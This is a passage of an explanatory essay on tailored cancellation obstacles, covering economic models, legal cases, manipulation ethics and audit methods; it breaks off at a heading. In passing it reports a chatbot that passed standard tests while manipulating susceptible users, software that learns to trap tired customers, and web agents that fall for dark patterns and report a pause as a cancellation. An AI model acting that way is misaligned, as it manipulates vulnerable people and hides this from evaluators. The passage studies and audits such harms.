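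**Not counting people who gave up.** Suppose that of the 50 late-night users in 100 who stay on the long route, 10 chose to and 40 ran out of patience. We can add a penalty, *λ*, for each person who gives up:

*V* · *P*(stay | *x*, *a*) − *C*(*a*) − *λ* · *P*(give up | *x*, *a*)

The long route's advantage at night is $18 per person, so any *λ* above $45 removes it (0.4 × $45 = $18). Telling the two groups apart is difficult. Accepting an offer or pressing "keep my plan" is a fairly clear sign that someone chose to stay. The next morning, the company could email everyone else a one-click link to finish cancelling, and count as kept only people who open the email but don't use the link.

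**Giving everyone the same route** rules out targeting but not sludge. If more than one in seven cancellations came late at night, the program would earn more by giving everyone the long route than the short one, and daytime users would get the obstacle too.

With a permanent "cancel now" link, the program can still choose between offers, but it can't hold Dan with extra screens because he can leave from any of them. Commercial tools already have this setting. Churnkey can show such a link throughout the process to customers in places including France, Germany, California and New York. Paddle's *Present full cancellation flows in all jurisdictions* (2024) describes a link on every screen in places where the law requires one-click cancellation. Both companies' clients can keep their offers and surveys, so they can still try to persuade customers to stay.

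Keeping the exit open looks like the most reliable of these changes because it doesn't depend on estimating anyone's state of mind. It would do less for a chatbot, since users can always leave the conversation and the obstacle is what the chatbot says to them.

### Who is responsible for a rule nobody wrote

In the day and night example, one person may have set the value of a customer, another may have designed the longer page, and a third may have connected the software to the customer database. None of them chose to target tired people. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* concludes that it is hard to hold any one designer, engineer or organization responsible in such cases.

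Definitions of dark patterns that require intent would exclude an obstacle that a system learned to use without anyone intending it. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, uses intent to separate dark patterns from badly designed pages. But a learned obstacle isn't an accident either, because the program kept it as a result of its success in stopping people from leaving. Whether the law requires intent is a separate question.

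The ambiguity is partly a choice by the people building the system. Before launch, they can decide who approves the objective and which pages the program may use. After launch, someone can regularly check which customers get the longest route and how many of them leave without either cancelling or accepting an offer. In the example, a two-row table comparing day and night would show the problem. If the company keeps the long route after seeing that table, it can no longer say that nobody chose it.

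The check requires enough people on a simple page for comparison. Chargebee's *Advanced Targeting* encourages clients to keep 1% to 5% of their traffic on a page with no offers, partly to measure what the other pages achieve. For a company with 1,000 cancellations a month, 5% is 50 people, only about five of whom would be cancelling late at night. Collecting 50 late-night cancellers would take ten months, but the routing program could learn to target them in one month.

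## Whether tailoring makes the harm worse

Sending only late-night users through the long route may do more or less harm than treating everyone the same, depending on which route the company would choose if it had to give everyone the same one. The table continues the day and night example, where each customer kept is worth $60 and the long route costs the company $6 per person in complaints. The long route raises the share of customers kept from 10% to 15% by day and from 10% to 50% at night.

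| | Half of cancellations come late at night | A tenth come late at night |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per person, short route for all | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Profit per person, long route for all | $13.50 | $5.10 |
| Profit per person, long route only at night | $15.00 | $7.80 |
| People in 100 who see the long route, without and with tailoring | 100, then 50 | 0, then 10 |
| People in 100 who stay only because of it, without and with tailoring | 22.5, then 20 | 0, then 4 |

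If half of the cancellations come late at night, a company that has to use one cancellation route for everyone picks the long one. Tailoring then burdens fewer people, because it spares those who cancel during the day, but it puts the whole burden on those who cancel late at night. If only a tenth of cancellations come late at night, the company would otherwise pick the short route for everyone, so tailoring creates sludge for people who would have had none.

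Tailoring mostly spares people hassle. In the first column, it halves the number who see the maze but cuts the number who give up by only a ninth, because 20 of the 22.5 people whom the uniform maze stops are late-night users, who still face the maze when it is tailored.

Even that small gain may not last, because tailoring can make an even longer route profitable. Suppose such a route would keep 60% of late-night users and no more daytime users than the ordinary long route, at a cost of $10 per person in complaints. If half of cancellations happen at night, giving it to everyone would earn the company $12.50 per person, less than the $13.50 from the ordinary long route, so a company limited to one route wouldn't use it. A company that can tailor would use it at night, because it would earn $26 from each late-night user instead of $24. The longer route would then stop 25 people in 100, more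 than the 22.5 stopped when everyone faced the ordinary long route.

The real cases are hard to place because nobody knows what the companies would have done otherwise. Amazon gave nearly everyone the long route, so tailoring might have let many Prime members cancel sooner. Uber may be closer to the second column. If the FTC's account is right, the longest route affected only people near renewal, and a company that had to use one route for all its customers might have hesitated to put everyone through 23 screens.

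### Who gives up when everyone gets the same obstacle

Uniform sludge can also mainly affect one group. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants that they were already enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, free for six months and then billed monthly, and varied what they had to do to decline. According to slides that Strahilevitz (2022) prepared for California's privacy agency, 11% of the control group kept the plan, compared with 26% of those shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. Counting people who quit the experiment as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%.

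Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. The mild version provoked no backlash, while the aggressive one made people angry. A company that wants to avoid a backlash would therefore tend to choose the mild version, which would harm less educated people more even if everyone saw the same screens.

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, expected a similar result but mostly didn't find one. They had 2,500 people in Britain review the website of BeanStocks, an investment product invented for the study. A pop-up then offered them the chance to invest at least £10. Some saw a neutral offer, and others saw one of three dark patterns, such as a faint "reject" button or wording that shamed people for refusing. The dark patterns worked on every group, and there was only weak evidence that income, education or age made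 a difference.

The two experiments measured different things. The American participants had the plan unless they opted out, whereas the British participants had to accept an offer and then choose an amount on a payment page. Zac and colleagues suspect that the Americans didn't really believe they would be charged, because the price hardly affected their choices. The criticism is fair, but the American design is closer to a subscription. Earlier results also conflict. One study found that less educated people were more susceptible, while another found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns.

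Individuals can differ even when the differences between groups are weak. Zac and colleagues cite work by Stango and Zinman, who found that the median American consumer had 10 of 17 possible biases. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated. This gives a company a reason to learn about customers individually, since targeting a category such as "no college degree" would miss most of the people its obstacles could stop.

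A $30 saving is worth more to someone who is short of money, which raises *b* and makes them more likely to persist. But if they also work long hours and have other bills to sort out, each screen may be harder to get through, which raises *c* and makes them less likely to persist. These effects may partly cancel out, so income could be a poor predictor of who persists.

Disability more clearly raises *c*. If a customer who uses a screen reader needs three times as long for each page, six screens take her as long as 18 take Ruth. Mehrhof and Nord's results suggest that depression may have a similar effect. The same reasoning applies to the time and trouble of claiming public benefits, which researchers call "administrative burden", except that an applicant who gives up may lose money she needs for rent.

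An invented example shows why small groups are most at risk from tailoring. Suppose a tenth of a company's customers are disabled, and a maze would stop half of them and a fifth of everyone else. Each person stopped is worth $30 to the company, but showing the maze to one person costs it $8 in complaints. Showing it to everyone would bring in an average of $6.90 per person, so a company limited to one route wouldn't use it. But showing it to disabled customers would bring in an average of $15 each. Software that recognized them by the time they spend on each page would show the maze only to them, without any record of who is disabled. With a single route, they were protected because there were too few of them to make a maze for everyone profitable.

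### When a firm profits from mistakes

Economists have often found favorable effects when sellers learn more about buyers. For example, a seller that can charge people different prices may serve some whom a single price would exclude. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, point out that this reasoning assumes the seller learns what people want. They study what happens when the seller instead learns who misjudges their own future behavior. They call such people "naive" and those who judge it correctly "sophisticated."

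Their main example is a bank with no competitors that charges one fee for keeping an account and another for each dollar overdrawn. Some customers overdraw by $2 more than the others, either because they value the convenience or because they mistime their bills. The table applies the formulas to a bank where a quarter of customers are heavy overdrafters.

| | Heavy overdrafters value the convenience | Heavy overdrafters make mistakes |
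|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee per dollar if the bank can't tell customers apart | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Fee for heavy overdrafters if it can | $0 | $2 |
| Fee for everyone else if it can | $0 | $0 |
| Change for each heavy overdrafter | −$5 | −$3 |
| Change in the bank's profit per customer | +$1.375 | +$0.375 |
| Change in total welfare per customer | +$0.125 | −$0.375 |

In the first case, heavy overdrafters know what the account is worth to them, so the bank can charge them more for it. The bank no longer needs an overdraft fee, which had discouraged useful overdrafts. In the second case, heavy overdrafters underestimate how much they will overdraw and won't pay extra for the account. The bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee, so it raises that fee as far as it can.

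Heavy overdrafters lose in both cases, and lose more in the first. But in the first case the bank gains more than they lose, and people willing to pay that much for an account may be fairly well off. In the second, the naive customers lose twice as much in total as the bank gains, and people who make financial mistakes tend to have lower incomes.

Competition doesn't solve the problem. Under perfect competition, ordinary price discrimination has no effect in this example, because every bank already offers free overdrafts. Profits from customers' mistakes survive competition because customers don't compare banks on a cost they don't expect to pay. Banks compete for those profits by making accounts cheaper, which also benefits sophisticated customers. Once banks can tell naive customers from sophisticated ones, each sophisticated customer loses that subsidy, worth 12.5 cents in the example,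 and each naive customer loses $1.125, while the banks gain nothing.

Heidhues and Kőszegi get a very different result for contracts that renew at a higher price. There, everyone expects to shop around, but only sophisticated customers do. The waste is the effort they spend on avoiding the charge. Write *a* for the extra charge that naive customers end up paying, *k*(*a*) for the cost of avoiding it, and *α* for the share of customers who are naive. The firm raises the charge until

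*k*′(*a*) = *α*

Raising the extra charge by one dollar earns the firm an average of *α* dollars per customer. But since all customers expect to go to the trouble of avoiding the charge, the firm has to lower its advertised price by *k*′(*a*) to keep them interested.

Suppose a quarter of customers are naive, and avoiding a charge of *a* dollars takes *a*²/40 dollars' worth of effort. If the firm can't tell customers apart, it adds a $5 charge, and sophisticated customers each waste 62.5 cents' worth of effort avoiding it, or 47 cents averaged over all customers. If the firm can tell them apart perfectly, it charges the naive an extra $20 and the sophisticated nothing extra, so nobody wastes effort. Total welfare is then as high as it can be, but the naive face four times the extra charge and get back only part of it through a lower advertised price.

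This is the best economic argument for tailored obstacles, since Ruth would no longer waste an evening on six screens that would not have stopped her. But the argument depends on very good predictions. If the firm can only sort customers into two equal groups, one 15% naive and the other 35%, it adds $3 for the first and $7 for the second. The average waste rises slightly, to 49 cents. The typing and screen-time studies suggest that companies relying on such signals would be closer to this case than to perfect information.

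The argument also treats a dollar that moves from Dan to the company as no loss, but that transfer is what people object to. Dan wastes effort, too, on the screens he gets through before he gives up. Heidhues and Kőszegi leave open what happens when several kinds of waste occur together. In 2017 they conceded that there was little direct evidence of firms targeting naive customers, though they thought such targeting was likely.

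Someone can also be tired without being naive. If Dan knew about the maze when he signed up, he could have insisted on a cheaper subscription or gone elsewhere. The model applies to him only if he expected cancelling to be easy.

### What kind of wrong it is

Suppose Dan faces six screens at midnight, gives up on the fourth and loses $30. Ruth might have faced six screens too, or only one. Dan loses the same amount either way, so anyone who thinks he was treated worse if Ruth faced only one needs a reason other than the money.

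Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. People can weigh an argument, resist a temptation or push back against a threat, but they can't respond in these ways to an influence they don't know about, so the decision is no longer fully their own. An influence can be manipulative without being targeted, but targeting makes it more worrying because targeted influence is more likely to work.

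Susser and colleagues give an example that resembles a cancellation screen. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes told them they were just short of an arbitrary earnings figure. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because the pressure was in plain sight and not significantly targeted. They would worry if the app secretly timed the messages for when a driver had bills due.

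By that standard, the uniform maze pressures Dan but doesn't manipulate him, because he can see the company wants him to stay. It may still be wrong for other reasons. In the tailored version, the screens are just as visible, but Dan can't see why he got them. Susser and colleagues think people's ordinary assumptions about an influence should hold, even if people don't understand every influence on them. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette pack assumes health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put it there, she would have been manipulated. Dan assumes he is going through the company's normal procedure. If he knew he got the long route because it was midnight, he could wait and cancel in the morning.

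Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional, so their account does not easily cover a rule that a program found by itself. But they focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This arguably includes a company letting software choose obstacles from personal data, and more clearly includes a company continuing to do so after it has seen the results.

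Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, defines targeted manipulation more narrowly, as covertly exploiting a particular person's vulnerabilities to steer that person toward the manipulator's interests and away from their own. She considers it closely related to fraud and coercion because markets treat a choice as a sign of consent, and a manipulated choice no longer shows consent.

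This fits subscriptions well. If silence counts as consent, a company that places obstacles where a customer is most exhausted gets that consent when it means least. But making Ruth face the same obstacles doesn't make Dan's silence better evidence of consent. Martin's concern about consent therefore applies to both the tailored and the uniform versions, though only the tailored one meets her definition.

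The clearer difference is that a company can build a uniform maze without knowing anything about Dan, but it has to know his weaknesses to tailor one to him. Martin compares data companies to lawyers and financial advisers, who also learn their clients' weaknesses but, unlike the companies, have professional duties not to use them against the client.

In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Helberger, Sax and colleagues object to treating vulnerable consumers as a special group. European consumer law has traditionally contrasted an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, with consumers who are vulnerable because of traits such as age or infirmity. Helberger and colleagues argue that everyone is potentially vulnerable online, because companies can keep experimenting until they find what works on each person. In their view, vulnerabilities "are the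 product of digital consumer markets" and not an unfortunate side effect.

One example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around the real world to hatch eggs and catch creatures. Its developer, Niantic, can change which creatures hatch, see how this affects sales of the incubators used to hatch the eggs, and then run an event with a popular creature and a discount on incubators. A player's weakness for a particular event may not have existed until Niantic designed the event.

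Helberger and colleagues also distinguish potential vulnerabilities from those that have taken effect. A company that holds a profile of what persuades Ruth has made her potentially vulnerable, even if it has only ever shown her the short route. On this view, some of the harm of tailoring occurs before anyone meets an obstacle. A company that keeps no profiles and puts the same obstacles in front of everyone harms Dan just as much that night, but it doesn't put Ruth at the same risk.

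How reassured Ruth should be by being spared depends on whether the software responds to a passing state or a lasting trait. Suppose it shows the long route late at night, and each person has a one in ten chance of cancelling then each time they cancel something. Over 20 cancellations, 88% of people would get the long route at least once, so the burden would be spread widely. If the late-night users are always the same shift workers, they bear the whole burden because they get the long route every time.

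Critics of the view that everyone is vulnerable worry that it will leave the people who most need protection without special attention. Helberger and colleagues reply that everyone can be at risk to different degrees. The mixed evidence on education fits that position fairly well. A rule that protected only people with little schooling would leave out many who give up easily, but some of the people it protected would need it more than others.

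### Using the same predictions to help

A company that can tell when Dan is tired could also use that knowledge to protect him. It could ask him to confirm an expensive purchase he makes at 1 a.m., or stop charging him for a service he seems to have forgotten.

The best evidence for such pauses comes from the BeanStocks experiment, in which people who had accepted the offer still had to get through a payment page. Far fewer completed it than had clicked "accept", and the dark patterns lost some of their effect. Zac and colleagues conclude that people are most vulnerable when a company already has their card details and can charge them with one click. But everyone who accepted got the same page, so the experiment is evidence for friction but not for tailoring it to each person.

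The evidence for tailored help is weaker. Martin cites an experiment by Warberg, Acquisti and Sicker, who matched privacy nudges to people's psychological traits and found that this didn't affect how much people disclosed. A protective pause can also be a nuisance, for example to a nurse who does all her shopping after a late shift and has to confirm her choices every night.

Defaults offer more room for improvement, though mostly because so many are badly chosen. Suppose 100 subscribers haven't used a $10-a-month service for three months. Seventy would rather stop paying. The other 30 want to keep the service and would find restarting it as annoying as losing $5. None of them does anything before the next bill.

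| Default | Who gets the wrong outcome | Cost to customers in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep charging everyone | 70 people who want to stop | $700 |
| Pause everyone | 30 people who want to continue | $150 |
| Follow a prediction that is right for 90% of each group | 7 who want to stop, 3 who want to continue | $85 |

Switching from the worse uniform default to the better one saves $550, and tailoring improves on the better one by another $65. Customers would gain most if the company chose a default in their interest, which it can do without profiling anyone.

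The same data can be used to help people and to sell to them. Helberger and colleagues discuss health apps, which users trust with details about their habits in return for support. The app may need those details to help someone exercise more, but its maker can also use them to work out when that person is most likely to buy a premium plan. Both can work better the longer someone uses the app.

Susser and colleagues argue that well-intentioned influence can still be manipulative. They imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. The friends have manipulated her, even though she is better off by her own standards, because they hid what they were doing.

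A protective pause can avoid this objection if it comes with an explanation, such as "You don't usually shop at this hour. Do you want to decide tomorrow?" An honest explanation for Dan's six screens would be that the company expects him to be too tired to finish. Few companies would want to say that, and Martin expects that people who were told such things would find it easier to walk away. Whether a company would be willing to explain why a customer got a particular screen is therefore a fairly good test of whose interests the screen serves. The test is imperfect because customers may click past the explanation without reading it.

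### Sparing the people who would complain

When Ruth faces obstacles, she may write to the company, post a warning or contact a regulator. If the company then makes the process easier for everyone, Dan benefits without having done anything. If tailoring spares Ruth the obstacles, she has no reason to complain, and Dan loses the chance to benefit from her complaint.

Suppose that 1,000 people try to cancel, half of them late at night, and that 6% of daytime users and 2% of late-night users complain if they get the long route. Giving it to everyone produces 40 complaints, and giving it only to late-night users produces 10. Complaints fall by three quarters, but the number of people the long route stops from cancelling falls only from 225 to 200. A manager or regulator who judged the problem by the number of complaints would think the company had nearly fixed it.

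Martin notes a similar effect in advertising. When a company targets a message narrowly enough, the people who might recognize it as misleading never see it. Her example is the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which some misleading ads reached only the voters they were likely to sway. Those voters were poorly placed to warn anyone, and the people who could have corrected the ads didn't know they existed.

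Public anger is one of the few limits on how bad a uniform obstacle can get. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, the aggressive dark patterns kept the most people enrolled but also caused the backlash, so a company that had to treat everyone alike would have some reason to choose the mild ones. If it could predict who would get angry, it could use the aggressive version only on people who would put up with it. The experiment didn't test this, and people who seem likely to stay quiet sometimes complain, but the company would still have much less reason to hold back.

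## How tailored obstacles can be detected

If tailoring spares the customers who would have complained, someone else has to find the obstacle. A uniform obstacle is easy to document. A Prime member who recorded herself going through Iliad captured nearly the same screens that every other member on the same kind of device would have seen, and a journalist or regulator could check the recording by repeating the steps. When the obstacle is tailored, Dan can record his six screens, but the company can reply that most customers see only one and cite Ruth's recording as support.

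### What a crawler can see

Software can look for uniform designs on thousands of sites. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) built a program that chose a product, put it in the cart and went to the checkout, as a shopper would. It gathered 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shopping sites. The program split the pages it visited into about 13 million pieces of text, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest into 10,277 clusters for the researchers to look through. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of those sites, or about 11%. They also sent the program back to some sites every four hours for five days, which revealed stock counts that fell on a fixed schedule regardless of what people bought.

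The 11% figure is a minimum, because the program analyzed only text and visited only product, cart and checkout pages. It had no subscriptions, so it could not test how hard they were to cancel. Mathur and colleagues listed 31 sites where canceling was hard, based on the sites' own disclosures, such as terms that required members to phone customer service.

Such a crawl is even less suited to finding tailored obstacles. All the visits came from two computers at Princeton University, so a site that adapted its pages to each visitor's past would have shown the program only one version. Mathur and colleagues did find that Qubit, a marketing company, advertised messages about other shoppers' activity and said the messages were tailored to each user's preferences and background. But they could check whether such messages were fake only when the code that generated them ran in the visitor's browser,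 and they set aside messages that came ready-made from a company's server. Software that scores customers and picks their cancellation page would normally run on the server too.

Newer tools use AI agents that can work through multi-step processes. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5 try to go through the steps for requesting a copy of one's own data from 456 data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information. The agent stopped before sending each request. It got through the process on 81% of the sites, and anti-bot barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused about a quarter of the failures. On a sample that people had also examined, the agent was right 86.7% of the time about whether a given dark pattern was present. It caught 91% of the cases where a site added unnecessary steps, but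 only 40.5% of those where a site hid information.

Comparing a short route with a long one mostly means counting steps, so agents like this could make it easy to repeat the same cancellation hundreds of times. The study wasn't designed to find such differences. Only one person went through the request procedures in the human-checked sample, and Sun and colleagues concede that this may not capture all variations.

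Agents are also imperfect stand-ins for customers. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that they fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time, and that the more capable agents were the most vulnerable. An agent that is supposed to cancel might accept a one-month pause and report success. Agents also don't get tired, so software that had learned which customers give up might treat an agent like Ruth and show it the short route.

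### How many accounts it takes

Suppose a share *p* of customers get the long route, and an auditor tries to cancel *n* accounts that are a fair sample of all customers. The chance that none of them gets the long route is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 2% of customers get it, 50 accounts will miss it 36% of the time.

| Share of customers who get the long route | Chance that 50 accounts all miss it | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
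|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |

For small shares, the number in the last column is about 3/*p*.

Getting a fair sample is harder. If the software gives the long route only to people who have abandoned a form before, auditors won't find it with new accounts, whether they create 50 or 10,000. They will also miss it if it appears only late at night and they test during office hours.

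Friction triggered by an account's state is easier to detect than friction set by a learned score, because a tester can put an account into any state she suspects of triggering it. Someone who cancelled a different Uber One account on each day of a monthly billing cycle would have run into the 48-hour rule. With a learned score, outsiders don't know which states to try.

### Accounts with a past

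Researchers who study social media have a similar problem, since an empty account doesn't get the recommendations that a longtime user gets. One solution is a "sock puppet", a fake account that the researcher gives a history. Some researchers have given YouTube accounts politically slanted viewing histories and tracked what the site recommended next.

A sock puppet account for testing cancellation would need months of payments, some late-night use, a few unopened billing emails and perhaps an abandoned refund form. At $10 a month, 149 accounts with three months of history would cost about $4,500, and each might be usable for only one attempt. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide that such accounts are fake to keep their results realistic, which is one reason they worry about anti-fraud laws.

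If some of these accounts get the long route, the auditor still won't know why. To find out, she can run a randomized audit, in which groups of accounts behave identically and differ in a single trait. Morosini, Cen and colleagues did this on the social network X in November 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). They wrote 14 fictional personas, each with a political outlook, and created 80 accounts for each. GPT-4o read the posts that X showed each account and decided whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

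For each persona, 20 accounts had a profile that matched the persona, 20 had a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so if the 20 accounts with a different birth date saw different posts on average, X had probably responded to the age.

Averaged over all the personas, changing a trait mostly made no clear difference. But the effects varied between personas by more than chance would explain, and the same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another. An auditor who looked only at the average could therefore miss tailoring.

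Auditing cancellation this way would cost much more. X is free, and each account saw about 180 posts, whereas an auditor would have to pay for every subscription and might get only one observation from each.

Someone testing with fake accounts would also have to guess which trait the obstacles are tailored to. Age and gender are easy to change, but Rossi, Carli and colleagues (2024), in *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, argue that vulnerability to dark patterns doesn't match the groups that the law traditionally protects. It also depends on factors such as mood and circumstances, which are difficult to simulate in a fake account.

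### Tailoring or an ordinary A/B test

Two customers may also get different routes because the company is running an A/B test. Such tests are routine, and *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of research on the method, found that they were most often run on websites. Screenshots showing six screens for Dan and one for Ruth therefore don't prove that the company tailored the routes.

An ordinary A/B test assigns pages at random, so the long route should reach every kind of customer about equally often. Suppose an auditor has 200 accounts with a history of abandoning forms and 200 that are identical except that they always finish. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second get the long route, she can be fairly sure that the assignment wasn't random, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one of every 200 audits.

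She needs more accounts if the company gives the long route to a smaller share of people. If it gives the long route to 6% of the first group and 2% of the second, she needs about 375 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 750 accounts, each with three months of history, would cost $22,500. Showing that a company is tailoring therefore takes far more accounts than seeing the long route once.

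Repeating the audit later helps distinguish an A/B test from a bandit algorithm. Both start by assigning pages more or less at random. When an A/B test ends, the company usually gives everyone the winning page, and the differences disappear. A bandit instead begins to favor the page that works best for each kind of customer. If the gap between the two groups grows over several months, the software is probably learning.

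An auditor who tests many traits will also get false alarms. At the usual significance threshold, one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance. Morosini and colleagues found about twice as many significant effects for individual personas as chance would predict. This is good evidence that X responded to some traits, but about half of those effects may be due to chance, with no easy way to tell which.

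### Records from real customers

Real customers have the histories that fake accounts lack, and they can volunteer records of what a company showed them. This is called data donation, and it is often done through a browser extension or by exporting data. Most of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees did this on a small scale by sharing parts of their AI companion chats.

For cancellation, the main difficulty is getting enough volunteers. If 5,000 customers of one company install a recording tool and 4% of them try to cancel in a given month, the researchers record 200 attempts. If 2% of customers get the long route, the recordings will include about four examples of it. The volunteers will probably also be more like Ruth than Dan, because installing a research tool and keeping it running takes some patience. Since the researchers can't assign anyone a history, they can't be sure which part of a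 customer's history triggered the long route.

### One gambler's file

In Britain and the European Union, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A recovering gambling addict, known in court as RTM, made such requests to Sky Betting and Gaming, an online gambling company he had used for almost a decade, and to related third parties. The requests were part of his recovery, according to Reed Smith's *2025 UK data protection cases overview*.

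Sky Betting held a large amount of detailed information about him, but his lawyers said this was only a small portion of what it disclosed after he sued, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. The evidence showed that the company kept about 500 pieces of behavioral data on each customer it tracked and updated them continuously. It used models to predict how customers would behave and fed their responses to its marketing back into the process.

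The models had labeled RTM a "high-value" customer. They never rated his risk high enough for the company to stop marketing to him, because the financial triggers were far above what a man of his modest means could spend, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. Sky Betting argued that he must have noticed how closely the marketing was tailored to him. The judge believed his denial and found that he was "genuinely astounded" by the scale of the operation and even by its existence.

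In April 2026, the Court of Appeal set aside a January 2025 High Court ruling that Sky Betting had acted unlawfully because RTM's gambling problem had impaired his ability to consent. The appeal judges held in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) that consent depends on what a person outwardly did and how the company asked, not on what was in the person's mind. They also noted that Sky Betting had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and that the High Court had not found that the company had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler.

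The case has to go back to the High Court, which has not yet decided RTM's claims that the company used his data unfairly. In July 2026 he asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, and Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent* reports that he was still waiting for an answer. Sky Betting accepts that it profiled customers for marketing, but the parties dispute whether the profiling was lawful.

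RTM complained about marketing that encouraged him to gamble, not about obstacles that kept him from leaving. The same kind of request might reveal a score for giving up or a log of cancellation screens. Dan might learn that his score was 0.7 and that he got six screens, but he wouldn't learn that Ruth got one. A few hundred customers could make that comparison by pooling their files.

Someone also has to make the request and complete it. Sun and colleagues' agent found barriers, such as demands for government identification, in nearly half of the request procedures it completed at the data brokers for which they had no human results to check against. People who give up easily are therefore less likely to obtain the file that would show how a company treats them.

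### Looking inside the company

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study certain risks to society. In principle, they could compare the steps that thousands of real customers went through, without creating fake accounts. But they need an approved project and a company that cooperates. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Many subscription services are also too small for these rules or aren't platforms as the Act defines them.

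Regulators with the power to demand records are best placed to detect tailored obstacles. By demanding records, the FCA learned that most of the insurance firms in its sample were predicting which customers would renew at a higher price. A customer could hardly have worked that out by comparing her renewal letter with a neighbor's, because differences in risk would also have affected their prices.

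For a cancellation page, the most useful record is a log of which route each customer got, along with the time, any score the software used, and what the customer did next. A regulator could use the log to check whether customers with the same plan and billing date got different routes, and whether the routes varied with the score.

Records of the company's experiments show how many people each route stopped, and may show whether managers knew that the long route worked mainly on one group. Randomized experiments run by the platforms give the strongest evidence about personalization, as Morosini and colleagues note, but these experiments are rare, and the companies decide whether to run them.

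The regulator should also ask what the software was trained to maximize and which pages it could choose from. If training counts everyone who doesn't finish cancelling as a success and the software can add screens, training pushes it toward the longer route, even if it hasn't learned to use it yet. Standard tests of the model are a poor substitute for this information, since Williams and colleagues' chatbot passed such tests while manipulating the 2% of users who were susceptible.

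Internal emails may help less than they did in the Uber case. Uber's staff discussed the 48-hour rule because people had to write it and explain it to customers. A rule that software learns may not appear in any document.

### Rare, or hard to see

No public case documents personalized friction in its full form. Either few companies use it, or many do and outsiders can't tell.

Tailored obstacles are probably rare. To use them, a company needs a longer cancellation page to show, a signal that predicts who will give up, and enough cancellations to learn from. The known signals are mostly weak, and offering a discount is a safer way to keep a customer than making cancellation difficult. The FTC obtained internal documents from Amazon and Uber, and the FCA examined two dozen insurance firms, but neither regulator reported an obstacle tailored to the individual. They found a difficult cancellation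 process that was the same for everyone at Amazon, a rule based on a date at Uber, and personalized prices with the same phone call for everyone at the insurers.

How strongly these three investigations suggest that tailored obstacles are rare depends on how likely the investigators were to notice them. Suppose an investigation has an 80% chance of revealing the practice at a company that uses it. If half of all such companies tailor their obstacles, three investigations would all find nothing about 22% of the time. If only 5% do, they would all find nothing 88% of the time, so the results would be about four times as likely if the practice is rare. But the investigators were looking for other things. If they had only a 20% chance of noticing, the figures become 73% and 97%, and the results hardly favor either view.

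The companies weren't a random sample either. Regulators decide whom to investigate partly based on complaints, and a company that tailors its obstacles well gets fewer complaints. Regulators may therefore mostly find companies that give everyone the same obstacles.

Related cases also suggest that tailoring can stay hidden for a long time. Insurers charged millions of people more for staying with them, and a regulator had to demand data to find out how they chose whom to charge. RTM didn't notice that his own behavior was shaping the offers he got. But both cases involved prices or marketing, which companies have tailored for decades, so they aren't evidence that companies also tailor obstacles.

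The evidence so far weakly suggests that tailored obstacles are uncommon on cancellation pages, mainly because commercial cancellation software seems to learn which page or discount to show, not how many steps to add. The evidence is weak because hardly anyone has looked for tailored obstacles in a way that would have found them.

The best evidence that personalized friction is rare would be logs from a random sample of large subscription companies in which customers' routes were unrelated to their predicted chance of giving up. A randomized audit would also help if it found no difference between several hundred accounts with a history of quitting and several hundred without one, though only for the companies and traits it tested.

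Investigators could show that the practice exists with a single company's log, if it recorded longer cancellation routes for customers scored as likely to give up than for others with the same plan, billing date and hour. To show that the practice is common, they would have to find the same pattern at several companies chosen for reasons other than complaints. An advertisement for cancellation software that adjusts the number of steps for each customer would be weaker evidence, but anyone could find it without a court order.

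## What the law can reach

Suppose a regulator learns from a streaming company's log that 98% of departing customers can cancel on one page, while the other 2% must go through six screens because the company's software predicts that they will give up. Legislators wrote hardly any of the relevant laws with such a case in mind, so the outcome depends on what each law requires the regulator to prove.

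### Proving that the route is too hard

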